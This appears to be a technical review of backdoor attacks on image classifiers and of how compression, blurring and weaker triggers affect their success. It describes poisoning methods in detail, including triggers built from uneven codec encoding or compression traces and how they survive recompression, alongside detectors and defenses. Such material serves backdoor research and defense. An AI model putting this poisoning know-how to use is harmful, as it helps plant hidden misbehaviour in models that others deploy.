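FTrojan's 12.53% ASR probably does not reflect even a weak backdoor, because a clean network would also score about 10% if the experimenters counted images of the target class. A second experiment, in which FTrojan's ASR was 1.13%, supports this reading. The attacker there wants each class mistaken for the next one in the list, so no image's true label is also its target and a clean network scores close to zero.

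The CelebA results need the same correction. With ResNet-18, FTrojan had an ASR of 31.16%, higher than on CIFAR-10, and BppAttack had an ASR of 32.73%. *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression* (Duan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) forms its eight CelebA classes in the same way and reports an ASR of 28.08% for distortions that did not activate its backdoor. If the target class was the same in both studies, almost nothing of either trigger survived. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes, the same distortions gave an ASR of only 0.55%, so FTrojan's 30.61% there means that part of its trigger survived.

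WaNet did best, which Li, Chen and Chen attribute to its warp, because compression damages a warp less than it does fine patterns. A displaced edge is still displaced after compression. But WaNet's ASR depended heavily on the network, and networks that learned more of the backdoor also lost more clean accuracy. ResNet-18 lost almost 9 points and MobileNetV2 only about 2. Compression probably made warped and unwarped pictures so alike that a network sensitive enough to recognize the warp also detected it in clean pictures. A user who expected 93% accuracy and got 85% would have reason to reject the model, so the 77.58% overstates how useful the surviving backdoor would be.

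### Other codecs and clean-label attacks

Li, Chen and Chen repeated the experiment with five more codecs. JPEG 2000 is a later standard that transforms larger areas of the image instead of JPEG's separate blocks. BPG uses a method from video compression, and Cheng-2020 and ELIC are neural networks like Mbt-2018. These are the ASRs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, in percent.

| Codec | FTrojan | BppAttack | WaNet |
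|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 10.82 | 43.92 | 73.29 |
| JPEG 2000 | 12.35 | 48.27 | 75.09 |
| BPG | 13.07 | 44.97 | 76.97 |
| Mbt-2018 | 12.53 | 44.17 | 77.58 |
| Cheng-2020 | 11.89 | 43.73 | 77.32 |
| ELIC | 12.64 | 46.73 | 78.32 |

For any one attack, ASR differs by at most about 5 points between the best and worst codecs, while the choice of network changed WaNet's ASR by 61 points. The damage therefore does not come from a peculiarity of JPEG, such as its 8×8 blocks. ASR did fall as Li, Chen and Chen raised the compression rate. Their compression was fairly strong, with JPEG files for GTSRB averaging 1.92 bits per pixel, about a twelfth of the 24 bits in an uncompressed color pixel.

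Clean-label attacks also failed. Li, Chen and Chen tested Sleeper Agent and Narcissus on GTSRB. Both attacks add small, carefully computed changes to the training images, and after compression their ASRs were 10.04% and 17.27%, respectively. Because every poisoned image has a correct label, no label conflict pushes the network to learn a weakened trigger, so these attacks tolerate even less damage to the trigger than the others.

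An attacker who knows the codec can prepare for it. In a separate test on GTSRB, Li, Chen and Chen included the Cheng-2020 codec when computing the Narcissus trigger, so that it would still work after compression. The ASR with that codec rose from 23.54% to 67.53%, but when they sent the same trigger through ELIC, the ASR was 11.07%. The improved trigger was useful only with the codec it was made for, though a test with two codecs can't establish how general this is.

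### Are high frequencies the cause?

Li, Chen and Chen attribute these failures to the loss of high frequencies. Codecs discard fine detail first, and fine detail is what hides these triggers from people. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) points out that most of the energy in natural pictures is in the low frequencies, so they have little fine detail of their own.

To test the explanation, Li, Chen and Chen removed the high frequencies from test images with intact triggers. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves, as JPEG's cosine transform does. When they gave the filtered images to the backdoored models, the ASR fell sharply. So a network that has learned the complete trigger relies on the trigger's high-frequency part.

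This is less obvious for WaNet than for FTrojan, since a smooth warp is not fine detail. But warping an image requires interpolating between pixels, which slightly changes its texture. Nguyen and Tran had already found that networks trained in the usual way tended to learn these pixel-level traces instead of the warp. They changed the training procedure to prevent this, which an attacker who only supplies data cannot do.

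The Fourier test leaves a gap in the argument because it removes detail at test time, after the network has learned the trigger, whereas the main experiment damages the trigger before training. A network trained without the high frequencies might learn whatever remained of the trigger, and ResNet-18 evidently did so to some extent with WaNet. The test also can't separate the effect of losing detail from that of other damage. FTrojan's trigger is in the color components, which JPEG stores at reduced resolution and rounds more coarsely than brightness, so its failure under JPEG may have as much to do with color as with frequency. Training on images that had lost only their high frequencies would be a more direct test.

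Even so, the explanation is probably broadly right. It accounts for the similar results of six quite different codecs, and it is consistent with *Checkerboard* (2026), where JPEG at qualities from 50 to 85 and removing high-frequency coefficients each suppressed the same pixel-level trigger on CIFAR-10.

### Compression artifacts as the trigger

Lossy compression leaves traces, such as faint ripples near edges and small steps between neighboring blocks. In *Everyone Can Attack*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used these traces as the trigger, so there is no separate pattern for compression to destroy. The poisoned training images are ordinary pictures saved as JPEGs with the target label, and the benign images are unchanged. The network learns to connect the traces with the label, and anyone can then activate the backdoor at test time by saving a picture as a JPEG.

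With 5% of the training set poisoned, the ASR was 99% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA. On CIFAR-10, poisoning just 0.1% of the training set (about 50 images) brought the ASR close to 100% if the attacker compressed the poisoned images at quality 30. The ASR fell as the quality rose, because milder compression leaves fainter traces. The clean-label version also approached 100% at quality 30 with 10% of the target class poisoned, which is 1% of all CIFAR-10 images.

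Yang and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor trained on one format reacts to another. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with JPEG traces had an ASR of 41% on WebP files, while a network trained with WebP traces had an ASR of 92% on JPEG files. Yang and colleagues suggest that WebP leaves weaker traces, so a network that has learned to detect them can also detect JPEG's stronger ones.

The obvious weakness is that people routinely save pictures as JPEGs. Yang and colleagues report 96% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only for images without the extra compression. A customer who tested the model on ordinary JPEG photographs might see nearly all of them assigned to one class and discover the problem within minutes.

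Duan and colleagues extended the idea to an attacker who also controls training. Their method adjusts JPEG's rounding steps and the network's weights together, so that the network learns to recognize JPEG compression in general instead of the traces of one setting. With ordinary JPEG files, the ASR was above 97.5% at quality 90 and above 99% at every lower quality they tested, down to 10. When they kept the rounding steps fixed during training, the model still had an ASR of 99.99% on its own poisoned GTSRB images but reacted much less reliably to JPEG files of other qualities. JPEG 2000 compression, color quantization and added noise did not activate the backdoor.

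They concede that ordinary users could activate the backdoor by accident. One remedy they tried, allowing coarser rounding during training, lowered the average ASR on ordinary JPEG files from 99.67% to 82.03%, but a model that mislabels four out of five JPEGs would still be hard to miss. The other remedy is to require a secret pattern as well as compression. This prevents accidental activation, but the attack then depends once again on a pattern that has to survive the compression.

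Both attacks assume that compression distinguishes the poisoned images from the rest. If a sender or a website compresses the entire dataset, benign images carry the traces too, so the traces no longer predict the label. Li, Zhai and colleagues had used the same effect to stop their network from learning ShrinkPad's black borders. Li, Chen and Chen measured the effect by compressing all images the same way. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 23.20% for Yang and colleagues' attack and 27.10% for Duan and colleagues' attack.

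These figures are above the roughly 10% that a clean network might score, presumably because a picture compressed twice still differs a little from one compressed once. They don't fairly measure the second attack, though, because Li, Chen and Chen replaced its joint adjustment with a fixed JPEG step. The joint adjustment was Duan and colleagues' main idea and the reason their backdoor reacted to so many settings. The comparison shows how well the traces survive when someone else compresses the dataset, which neither attack was designed for.

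The original attacks can also succeed when the benign images are already compressed. CelebA comes as JPEG files, and Yang and colleagues still measured an ASR of 100% on it after compressing the poisoned images once more. The attacks depend on the benign and poisoned images having different compression histories.

### An encoder that spends its bits unevenly

Li, Chen and Chen use this difference in history. Many codecs support region-of-interest coding, which stores one part of a picture more accurately than another, for example to keep a face sharp while saving space on the background. The encoder distributes its bits differently, but an ordinary decoder can still open the file.

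They use it for two attacks. The first tries to preserve an existing trigger by giving extra bits to the areas with the most fine detail. The second creates a trigger during compression instead of adding one beforehand. The encoder leaves some areas of each poisoned image very slightly sharper than others, in a regular pattern, while it treats benign images evenly. The network learns this pattern as the trigger. Since every image has gone through the codec, compression alone no longer reveals which images are poisoned, but the network can still recognize them by the pattern.

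The first method restored most of the attack success lost to compression. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the ASR rose from 12.53% to 94.91% for FTrojan, from 44.17% to 96.23% for BppAttack, and from 77.58% to 98.43% for WaNet. The two clean-label attacks on GTSRB reached only 45.24% and 50.26%.

A control experiment by Li, Chen and Chen suggests that their encoder adds a new trigger, although they conclude that it only revives the original ones. When they removed the FTrojan trigger from the poisoned GTSRB images and kept only the uneven compression, the ASR fell from 83.77% to 42.13%, which is still far too high for images without a trigger. BppAttack and WaNet gave similar results, at 48.00% and 40.76%. The ASR fell below 1% only when they also replaced the uneven compression with a random pattern. The network had evidently learned the uneven compression as a second cue. The recovery is therefore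 weaker evidence for the high-frequency explanation, because part of it came from a cue that the original attack did not contain.

The second method works better and is simpler. With Mbt-2018, its ASR was at least 99.46% in all twelve combinations of four networks and three datasets. With JPEG, it was 97.23% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Mbt-2018 and ResNet-18 was 93.28%, 0.3 points below an unpoisoned model's. Reducing the poisoning rate from 5% to 2% of the training set lowered the ASR from 100% to 98.91%. On GTSRB with JPEG, the average file grew by about 2%, from 0.962 to 0.981 KiB. Protecting FTrojan's trigger, by contrast, made files about 31% larger with the ELIC codec.

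An attacker seldom supplies all of a victim's data, so Li, Chen and Chen also mixed the poisoned GTSRB images with benign ones that had never passed through the attacker's encoder. The ASR stayed at 100% even when all the benign images were uncompressed. This test is easier for the attacker than it seems, because compression alone distinguishes the poisoned images from the benign ones, as in the attack of Yang and colleagues. Using benign images that other people had compressed at various settings would make the test harder for the attacker and closer to what a victim would collect from the internet.

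### A second compression

Images may be compressed again after the attacker has encoded them, so Li, Chen and Chen recompressed their GTSRB images with ordinary JPEG. They tested the uneven encoder with a coarse checkerboard of 2×2 areas and a fine one of 8×8. On a 64-pixel image, each coarse area is 32 pixels wide and each fine area is 8 pixels wide, the size of a JPEG block. The figures are ASRs in percent.

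| Attack | No second compression | Quality 90 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan, protected by the encoder | 89.34 | 25.56 | 17.87 | 10.83 |
| Uneven compression, 2×2 | 100 | 97.08 | 95.65 | 79.59 |
| Uneven compression, 8×8 | 100 | 96.57 | 88.87 | 73.27 |

The protected FTrojan trigger did not survive even a mild second compression, because the extra bits in the first file stop helping once another encoder distributes its own bits evenly. The uneven pattern lasted much better. The coarse version did best at every quality, since each of its areas covers many JPEG blocks and does not depend on any single one.

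Recompression at quality 50, used as a defense, lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 to 9.1 points and still left an ASR of more than 70%. The loss of clean accuracy suggests that only the test images were recompressed, because a network trained on equally compressed images would have adapted to them. If so, the table's results apply to an operator who compresses incoming images, and a victim who recompressed the training set might get different results.

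The gap between the coarse and fine patterns is also uncertain, despite the precise figures. At quality 75, clean accuracy was 96.81% for the coarse model and 92.84% for the fine model, although the encoder treats benign images the same way for both. Two training runs can evidently differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the trigger's survival, and the gap in ASR at quality 50 is only 6.3 points.

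A test with blurring supports the same conclusion, however, and here the damage definitely came before training. Li, Chen and Chen applied a Gaussian blur to all the training images. With a 3×3 blur, the coarse pattern kept an ASR of 100% and the fine one fell to 93.87%. With a 7×7 blur, the coarse pattern's ASR was 96.21% and the fine one's was 80.73%. They give no clean accuracy for these models, so the stronger blur's effect on it is unknown.

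### Detecting the uneven images

People could not pick out the images with uneven compression. In an inspection test on CIFAR-10, they misjudged 52.4% of the pictures, no better than guessing, compared with 8.3% for the opaque trigger of BadNets. The average PSNR was 37.4 dB.

A simple program that Li, Chen and Chen trained to separate poisoned from clean images by their frequencies did much better. It was a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted measurements, and its balanced accuracy was 86.9% for the coarse pattern and 71.0% for the fine one, where 50% is chance. The coarse pattern, which survives recompression better, is therefore also easier to detect. The classifier could separate the images even though poisoned and clean ones differed little on average in the statistics that specialists use to look for concealed messages. The average distance from clean images was 0.314 for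 the coarse pattern and 0.207 for the fine one, on a scale where values up to 5 count as negligible.

A detector with 71% accuracy would not protect a victim, though. Suppose the detector makes mistakes equally often on poisoned and clean images, 5% of the training set is poisoned, and the victim discards every flagged image. The victim would lose 29% of the clean images, and about 2.1% of the remaining set would still be poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 2% gave an ASR of 98.91%. At 86.9% accuracy, the victim would lose 13% of the clean images and reduce the poisoned share to about 0.8%, a rate that Li, Chen and Chen did not test.

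This detector was also trained on examples of the attack, which few victims would have. But it was very simple, and a more powerful detector might find the fine pattern too. Most of the general defenses that Li, Chen and Chen tried, including pruning and several ways of cleaning the input image, had little effect, though fine-tuning the model looked more promising. They did not propose or test a defense designed for this attack, such as searching for images whose sharpness varies in a regular pattern.

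All of these results come from 64×64 images. Stored photographs are usually much larger, and the training program shrinks them to the network's input size. Shrinking averages neighboring pixels and removes fine detail, so it could weaken a pattern made of small differences in sharpness. A coarse pattern might survive better, but experiments at a single size cannot show by how much. The attack also requires the sender to control the final encoding. If a website re-encodes every upload, the results after a second compression apply.

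## Fine and coarse trigger patterns under compression and blurring

In Li, Chen and Chen's tests, a regular pattern of uneven sharpness survived a second compression better when its areas were larger. The effect of size is easier to see in a pattern that varies only in brightness, where we can calculate it from a single JPEG block.

### One gray block at quality 50

Take an 8×8 block of uniform mid-gray and add a checkerboard of single pixels, alternately 7 levels lighter and 7 levels darker. All three color channels change equally, so the whole pattern is in the brightness component and loses nothing when the encoder reduces the color resolution. After the cosine transform, the pattern's largest coefficient is

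S(7,7) = ¼ × 7 × 5.126² ≈ 46

where 5.126 is what the alternating signs add up to along one side of the block after multiplication by the fastest cosine wave. The step for this coefficient in the standard's example table is 99. Since 46 is less than half of that, it rounds to zero. None of the pattern's other coefficients reaches even a fifth of its step, so they round to zero too, and the decoder returns a plain gray block.

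With 4×4 squares instead of single pixels, the block holds two light squares and two dark ones. The largest coefficient is again about 46, but it is now S(1,1), near the low-frequency end, where the step is 12. Dividing 46 by 12 gives 3.8, which rounds to 4, so the decoder restores 48. Two more coefficients of about −16 have steps of 17 and 19 and come back as −17 and −19. The rest round to zero, which makes the squares uneven. Pixels that were all 7 levels from gray end up between about 1 and 10 levels from it, but none changes from light to dark or from dark to light.

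Both patterns change every pixel by 7 levels, so both have a PSNR of about 31 dB. PSNR alone therefore does not predict which will survive.

The outcome also depends on the quality setting and the picture. At quality 75, the quantization step for the fine pattern's main coefficient is 50, so the coefficient's value of 46 rounds up to 50 and that part of the pattern survives. The detail in a real picture would also change the rounding, as in the earlier example of a trigger that compression made stronger.

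### The finest pattern as a trigger

*Checkerboard* uses the single-pixel pattern as the trigger in a clean-label attack. On CIFAR-10, the attacker lightens and darkens pixels by 10 levels in 20 images of the target class, which is 0.4% of that class and 0.04% of the training set. A ResNet-18 trained on this data had an ASR of 95.72%, averaged over five runs, and a clean accuracy of 94.55%, about the same as an unpoisoned network's.

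A second test used IN-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, at 224×224 pixels. The attack needed much heavier poisoning here, with a change of 16 levels in 520 images (40% of the target class), to reach an ASR of 83.76%. Networks without the backdoor assigned at most 5.20% of triggered images to the target class on any dataset, so the attack's success came from the backdoor.

A calculation led to this pattern, and it also shows why compression is a danger. A trigger should shift images in a direction in which photographs rarely differ from one another. For a pattern δ of strength α, *Checkerboard* measures the separation between clean and triggered images as

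(α²/2) δᵀ V⁻¹ δ

where V is the covariance matrix of the pixels, which describes how their values vary together in natural images. The value is large when the pattern runs along a direction of little natural variation. The attacker has no data from which to estimate V, and so assumes only that neighboring pixels in photographs tend to be alike. The problem then becomes maximizing

λ Σ (g_i − g_j)² + β Σ g_i²

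Here g_i is the pattern's value at pixel i, between −1 and 1. The first sum is over all pairs of horizontal and vertical neighbors, the second is over all pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. Both sums reach their maximum when every pixel is −1 or 1 and has the opposite sign to its neighbors, which gives the single-pixel checkerboard. In a pattern of 2×2 squares, just under half of the neighboring pairs differ.

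A fine trigger pattern stands out because photographs contain little fine detail, but JPEG also quantizes such detail coarsely. If an attacker moves the trigger to lower frequencies to protect it, it stands out less because photographs have more content there.

In tests of several patterns with the same 20 images and strength, using 2×2 squares lowered the ASR from 95.72% to 33.93%. But frequency is not the only factor. Random black-and-white noise has plenty of fine detail and reached only 4.15%, perhaps because a random crop leaves a regular pattern looking the same but shifts noise out of place. One-pixel stripes reached 84.01% when vertical and 58.44% when horizontal, a gap that *Checkerboard* does not explain.

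### Compression, blurring and deletion

To make the attack withstand filtering, the experimenters switched to 2×2 squares and poisoned more images. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, in percent. "Fine" means single-pixel squares in 20 poisoned images, and "coarse" means 2×2 squares in 100. The trigger always changes the training images by 10 levels. The columns marked "doubled" give the ASR when the attacker uses 20 levels at test time. Clean accuracy is for the model with the fine trigger.

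| Operation | Clean accuracy | Fine | Fine, doubled | Coarse | Coarse, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.55 | 95.72 | 99.99 | not given | not given |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 93.86 | 44.77 | 89.17 | 52.81 | 98.01 |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 92.41 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 47.54 | 98.44 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 91.49 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 23.87 | 94.64 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 89.73 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 3.10 | 52.67 |
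| Gaussian blur, 3×3, σ = 0.5 | 94.29 | 95.97 | 100 | 43.50 | 90.91 |
| Gaussian blur, 3×3, σ = 1 | 93.08 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 70.84 | 99.84 |
| Gaussian blur, 3×3, σ = 2 | 92.47 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 51.31 | 98.42 |
| Plain average, 3×3 | 93.00 | 65.07 | 88.57 | 23.92 | 81.17 |
| Plain average, 5×5 | 88.41 | 1.18 | 1.36 | 15.30 | 72.64 |
| Deleting 4×4 frequencies | 94.72 | 1.18 | 3.84 | 51.54 | 97.76 |
| Deleting 16×16 frequencies | 93.99 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 25.31 | 88.43 |

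JPEG compression at qualities 50 to 85 eliminated the fine trigger, even at doubled strength. The coarse trigger did better at every quality, but at quality 50 it worked only at doubled strength, and then about half the time. On IN-100, the fine trigger's ASR was at most 0.21% at these qualities, while the coarse trigger's was 20.66% at quality 50 and 31.61% at quality 75. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of square size, because the coarse attack used five times as many poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 650 instead of 520 on IN-100.

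*Checkerboard* does not make clear whether the training images went through the same operations as the test images. The clean accuracies suggest that they did. Averaging every 5×5 neighborhood of a 32-pixel picture removes much of the detail, and a network trained only on sharp pictures would probably lose far more than 6 points of accuracy. If the training images were also filtered, the table applies to a victim who filters the whole dataset, not to an operator who filters only incoming images.

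The losses under JPEG are also larger than the gray-block calculation would predict. At 10 levels instead of 7, the fine pattern's largest coefficient is 66. After compression it would be 99 at quality 50, 50 at quality 75 and 60 at quality 85, so a gray image would keep a good part of the pattern at all three settings. In the experiment, however, no trace of the backdoor remained. Real pictures have little detail of their own at this frequency, so their content is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It is therefore uncertain how much of the failure at quality 85 comes from rounding away high frequencies.

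### Why the type of blur matters

Away from the edges of the image, a 3×3 Gaussian blur with σ = 1 reduces the fine pattern to less than 1% of its strength and the coarse pattern to about 20%. With σ = 0.5, the blur leaves 33% of the fine pattern and 62% of the coarse one. This explains why the fine trigger kept its full ASR at σ = 0.5 and lost it at σ = 1, while the coarse trigger survived both.

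A plain average weakens the fine and coarse checkerboards equally. Any 3×3 window on either pattern contains five pixels of one sign and four of the other, so one ninth of the pattern's strength remains. A 5×5 window contains 13 and 12, which leaves one twenty-fifth. The fine trigger did better than the coarse one under the 3×3 average but worse under the 5×5 average. Since the filter doesn't favor either pattern, the coarse trigger's lead under the 5×5 average may come from its extra poisoned images.

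Very similar filters also gave very different results. In a 3×3 window, a Gaussian with σ = 2 is almost a plain average, with weights between 0.10 and 0.13 rather than all 0.11. It leaves 8% of the fine pattern, against 11% for the plain average. Yet the ASR was 0.85% with the Gaussian and 65.07% with the average. If the experimenters filtered the training images too, the pattern left by the average may have been just strong enough for the model to learn, and the pattern left by the Gaussian slightly too weak.

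### Removing only the high frequencies

The deletion test is the most direct evidence that the fine trigger depends on high frequencies. It applies a cosine transform to the whole image, zeroes the square group of coefficients with the highest horizontal and vertical frequencies, and transforms the image back. On CIFAR-10, deleting a 4×4 group (16 of the 1,024 coefficients in each color channel) lowered the fine trigger's ASR to 1.18% without reducing clean accuracy. JPEG at quality 50 lowered the ASR to about the same level but reduced clean accuracy by almost 5 points.

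The coarse trigger's survival in this test is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Its main frequency lies halfway up the frequency scale, so on a 32-pixel image even the 16×16 deletion removes only about a sixth of the pattern's energy. On the 224-pixel images of IN-100, a 16×16 deletion doesn't come near that frequency. Testing whether the coarse pattern can survive the loss of its own frequencies would require deleting a much larger group, which would probably reduce clean accuracy.

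*Checkerboard* also tests a defense for an operator who knows the exact pattern. It measures how strongly an image matches the fine checkerboard and subtracts that amount of the pattern. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.72% with this defense, but the ASR was still 50.04%, and 89.19% when the attacker doubled the trigger's strength. These ASRs are surprisingly high, because the subtraction should completely remove the added pattern at any strength, except in images with pure black or white areas, where pixels cannot get any darker or lighter and the trigger is incomplete from the start. *Checkerboard* does not test whether this exception accounts for the remaining ASR. Deleting high frequencies, a cruder defense, worked much better against the fine trigger.

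### The price of a coarser pattern

The coarse pattern needs more poisoned images or a stronger trigger at test time, and usually both. Even with 100 poisoned images, its ASR at the original strength was only 52.81% under JPEG at quality 95 and 43.50% under the mildest blur. Most of its high ASRs come from doubling the trigger's strength, which lowers the PSNR of the test images from about 28 dB to 22 dB. The poisoned training images don't change, so someone who inspects only the dataset would not see the stronger trigger.

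Nobody measured how visible the coarse pattern is. Its PSNR is nearly the same as the fine pattern's at equal strength, but people are less sensitive to very fine detail, so the 2×2 squares are probably easier to notice. The fine pattern does leave statistical traces. FREAK, a detector designed for high-frequency triggers, flagged 49.05% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images and 13.86% of the clean ones. A coarser pattern might escape this detector more often, but *Checkerboard* reports no such test.

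### A faint patch repeated ten times

Another way to strengthen a trigger is to repeat it. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) does this with vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into square patches and compute how relevant each patch is to every other. The attacker controls the training and alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting a faint trigger the size of one patch, 16×16 pixels. During training the trigger appears in one of nine places, but at test time it works in almost any of the 196 patches, with an average ASR between 97.70% and 99.99% on four datasets.

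The attacker can therefore put copies in several patches of the same test image. Liu and colleagues tested whether this helps against Gaussian filters, using CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the ASR in percent. The figures for one and ten copies are averages over fixed and random positions, and those for 20 copies are for random positions only.

| Dataset | Copies of the trigger | ASR, 3×3 filter | ASR, 5×5 filter |
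|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 84.77 | 22.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.90 | 71.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 100 | 67.57 |
| ImageNet subset | 1 | 48.34 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet subset | 10 | 99.61 | 3.91 |
| ImageNet subset | 20 | 99.21 | 5.66 |

On the ImageNet subset, using ten copies made the trigger almost immune to the 3×3 filter, but the 5×5 filter cut the attack's success rate to 3.91%. Ordinary errors could account for about 2 points of that, since these networks mislabeled about 18% of ordinary pictures. Neither filter lowered clean accuracy by more than 1.6 points in any run, so the defender gave up little by using the larger one.

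Liu and colleagues suggest that more copies make it likely that some will land in parts of the picture with a lot of content, where pixels withstand filtering better. A simpler explanation is that ten weakened copies add up to a stronger signal than one. Repeating a pattern does not change the detail inside each copy, though, and a filter that erases one copy will erase most of the others. That would explain why going from ten to twenty copies made so little difference.

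The trigger survived much better on CIFAR-10. The network takes 224-pixel images, so these 32-pixel images must have been enlarged about sevenfold before the trigger was added. Enlarged images are smooth, so a faint remnant of the trigger may stand out more than it would in a detailed photograph. If so, the CIFAR-10 result would be a poor guide to how well the trigger survives in full-size images.

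Repetition also makes the trigger less stealthy. Liu and colleagues report a PSNR of 53.8 dB for a single copy on the ImageNet subset, which is an extremely small change. Ten copies multiply the mean squared change by ten, which lowers the PSNR by 10 dB, to about 44 dB. That is still good, but the published stealth figures are not for the version of the attack that withstood the 3×3 filter.

Testing only the 3×3 filter would have suggested that the ten-copy trigger withstands blurring. A Gaussian filter's strength depends on σ as well as window size, but Liu and colleagues do not give σ. In *Checkerboard*, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 within the same 3×3 window reduced the fine trigger's ASR from 95.97% to 0.67%. A single filter setting therefore cannot establish that a trigger is robust. The test has to raise the filter's strength until either the attack fails or the clean accuracy becomes too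 low for the model to be useful.

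## Triggers that arrive weaker than the model was trained on

A filter that doesn't destroy a trigger usually weakens it, and the attack's success then depends on how the network responds to a weaker trigger than the one it learned. Lin and colleagues measured that response directly by weakening the trigger itself instead of applying a filter.

### Measuring strength

Lin and colleagues define a trigger's strength as the size of the change it makes to the clean image. They tested seven attacks in 13 configurations, and each attack has its own scale.

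| Attack | Trigger | What varies | Weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | White square | Opacity | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| BadNets | Small picture of a bomb, a flower or a Pokémon | Width in pixels | 2 to 10 (8 to 24 on CelebA) |
| Blended | Cartoon or noise over the whole image | Opacity | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| SIG | Sine wave added to the image | Amplitude | 4 to 20 (8 to 40 on CelebA) |
| BppAttack | Reduced range of colors | Color depth | 8 to 0 |
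| Compress | Traces of JPEG compression | Quality factor | 90 to 10 |
| WaNet | Slight warp | Size of the warp | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| Styled | One of three photo filters | Share of the filtered image in a mix with the original | 0.1 to 1.0 |

Opacity is α in the stamping formula. "Compress" is the JPEG attack of Duan and colleagues, reduced here to data poisoning. The scales have no common unit, so an opacity of 0.5 can't be compared with a JPEG quality of 50. Lin and colleagues list a universal measure as future work.

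For each configuration, they trained one network at each trigger strength and changed nothing else. They then tested every network on images triggered at every strength, so nine strengths give nine networks and 81 attack success rates. The datasets were CIFAR-10, GTSRB, CelebA and MNIST (28×28-pixel handwritten digits). They poisoned 5% of the whole training set, or 10% for CelebA.

### Reading the grid for handwritten digits

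The most detailed grid is for a 3×3 white square on MNIST, with 21 opacities from 0 to 1. These are the ASRs, in percent, from some of its 441 cells.

| Training opacity | Test opacity 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.1 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 35.5 |
| 0.15 | 62.6 | 89.6 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| 0.25 | 48.5 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| 0.50 | 10.0 | 78.6 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| 1.00 | 9.8 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 99.9 |

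The lowest value, 9.8%, means that the trigger has no effect. Zeros make up 9.8% of MNIST's test digits, and Lin and colleagues evidently included images of the target class in their count.

A backdoor trained with a faint trigger still works when the trigger is bolder, but the reverse does not hold. A network trained at opacity 0.25 and tested at 1.0 has an ASR of 98.6%, while one trained at 1.0 and tested at 0.25 has an ASR of 10.4%, barely above the floor.

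In the column for a test opacity of 0.25, the ASR rises with the training opacity, peaks at 97.1% for a training opacity of 0.30 in the full grid, and then falls. An attacker who expects the trigger to arrive faint therefore does best to train with one about as faint. This strategy has a limit, because the network hardly learns the trigger at a training opacity of 0.10 (top row).

The opacity at which an attack starts to fail is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The same paper has two MNIST grids for a white square trigger. With a training opacity of 1.0 and a test opacity of 0.5, the ASR is 76.8% in the first grid and 21.96% in the second.

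### The same asymmetry in other triggers

Li and colleagues found in 2020 that darkening the square at test time defeats the attack, but they trained at only one strength. When training and test strength are both varied, five quite different triggers behave alike on CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for a weak and a strong setting of each trigger.

| Trigger | Weak / strong setting | Trained weak, tested weak | Trained weak, tested strong | Trained strong, tested weak | Trained strong, tested strong |
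|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | Opacity 0.3 / 1.0 | 98.72 | 100 | 10.25 | 99.98 |
| Blended cartoon | Opacity 0.07 / 0.3 | 78.77 | 98.95 | 10.14 | 99.89 |
| Sine wave | Amplitude 10 / 20 | 66.28 | 96.51 | 19.77 | 96.52 |
| Warp | Size 0.6 / 2.0 | 94.06 | 99.86 | 26.43 | 99.83 |
| JPEG traces | Quality 80 / 10 | 84.50 | 85.39 | 15.93 | 93.08 |

When Lin and colleagues trained a network with the cartoon trigger at opacity 0.3, halving the opacity to 0.15 at test time cut the ASR from 99.89% to 14.42%. The network trained at opacity 0.07 still had an ASR of 98.72% on triggers at 0.15.

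How often a weaker trigger still works also depends on the network's architecture. In a comparison of eight architectures, networks trained on the opaque square and tested at an opacity of 0.2 had an ASR of 10.96% for ResNet-18 and 70.24% for SimpleViT, a vision transformer. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to SimpleViT being much larger, but one large network is not enough evidence to establish that.

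Patch size on CelebA is the clearest exception to the asymmetry. A network trained on an 8-pixel flower had an ASR of 99.84% at that size and 29.10% at 24 pixels, which is about the floor for this dataset. The larger flower is the stronger trigger by the paper's definition, but enlarging it also moves its petals and edges to other pixels. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the small overlap between the two sizes. A ring, whose small and large versions hardly overlap, behaved much like the flower. When trained at 8 pixels, both attacks still worked at 10 pixels but mostly failed at 12.

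Parts of the asymmetry were already known, but the full grid was new. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Madry trained networks on a faint trigger and tested them with the fully visible one. Wherever the faint trigger had an ASR above 20%, the visible one raised it to nearly 100%. Shokri Kalisa (2023) had questioned the habit of matching training and test strength in federated learning, where many contributors train one model without sharing their data. In *A4O* (2025), the ASR fell as the test trigger got weaker.

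### Why a strong training trigger leaves the network insensitive

Lin and colleagues call the failure on weaker triggers "overfitting". To explain it, they located the neurons that carry the backdoor and found that weaker test triggers produce activations closer to those of clean images. This describes what happens inside the network during the failure, but not why training on stronger triggers causes it.

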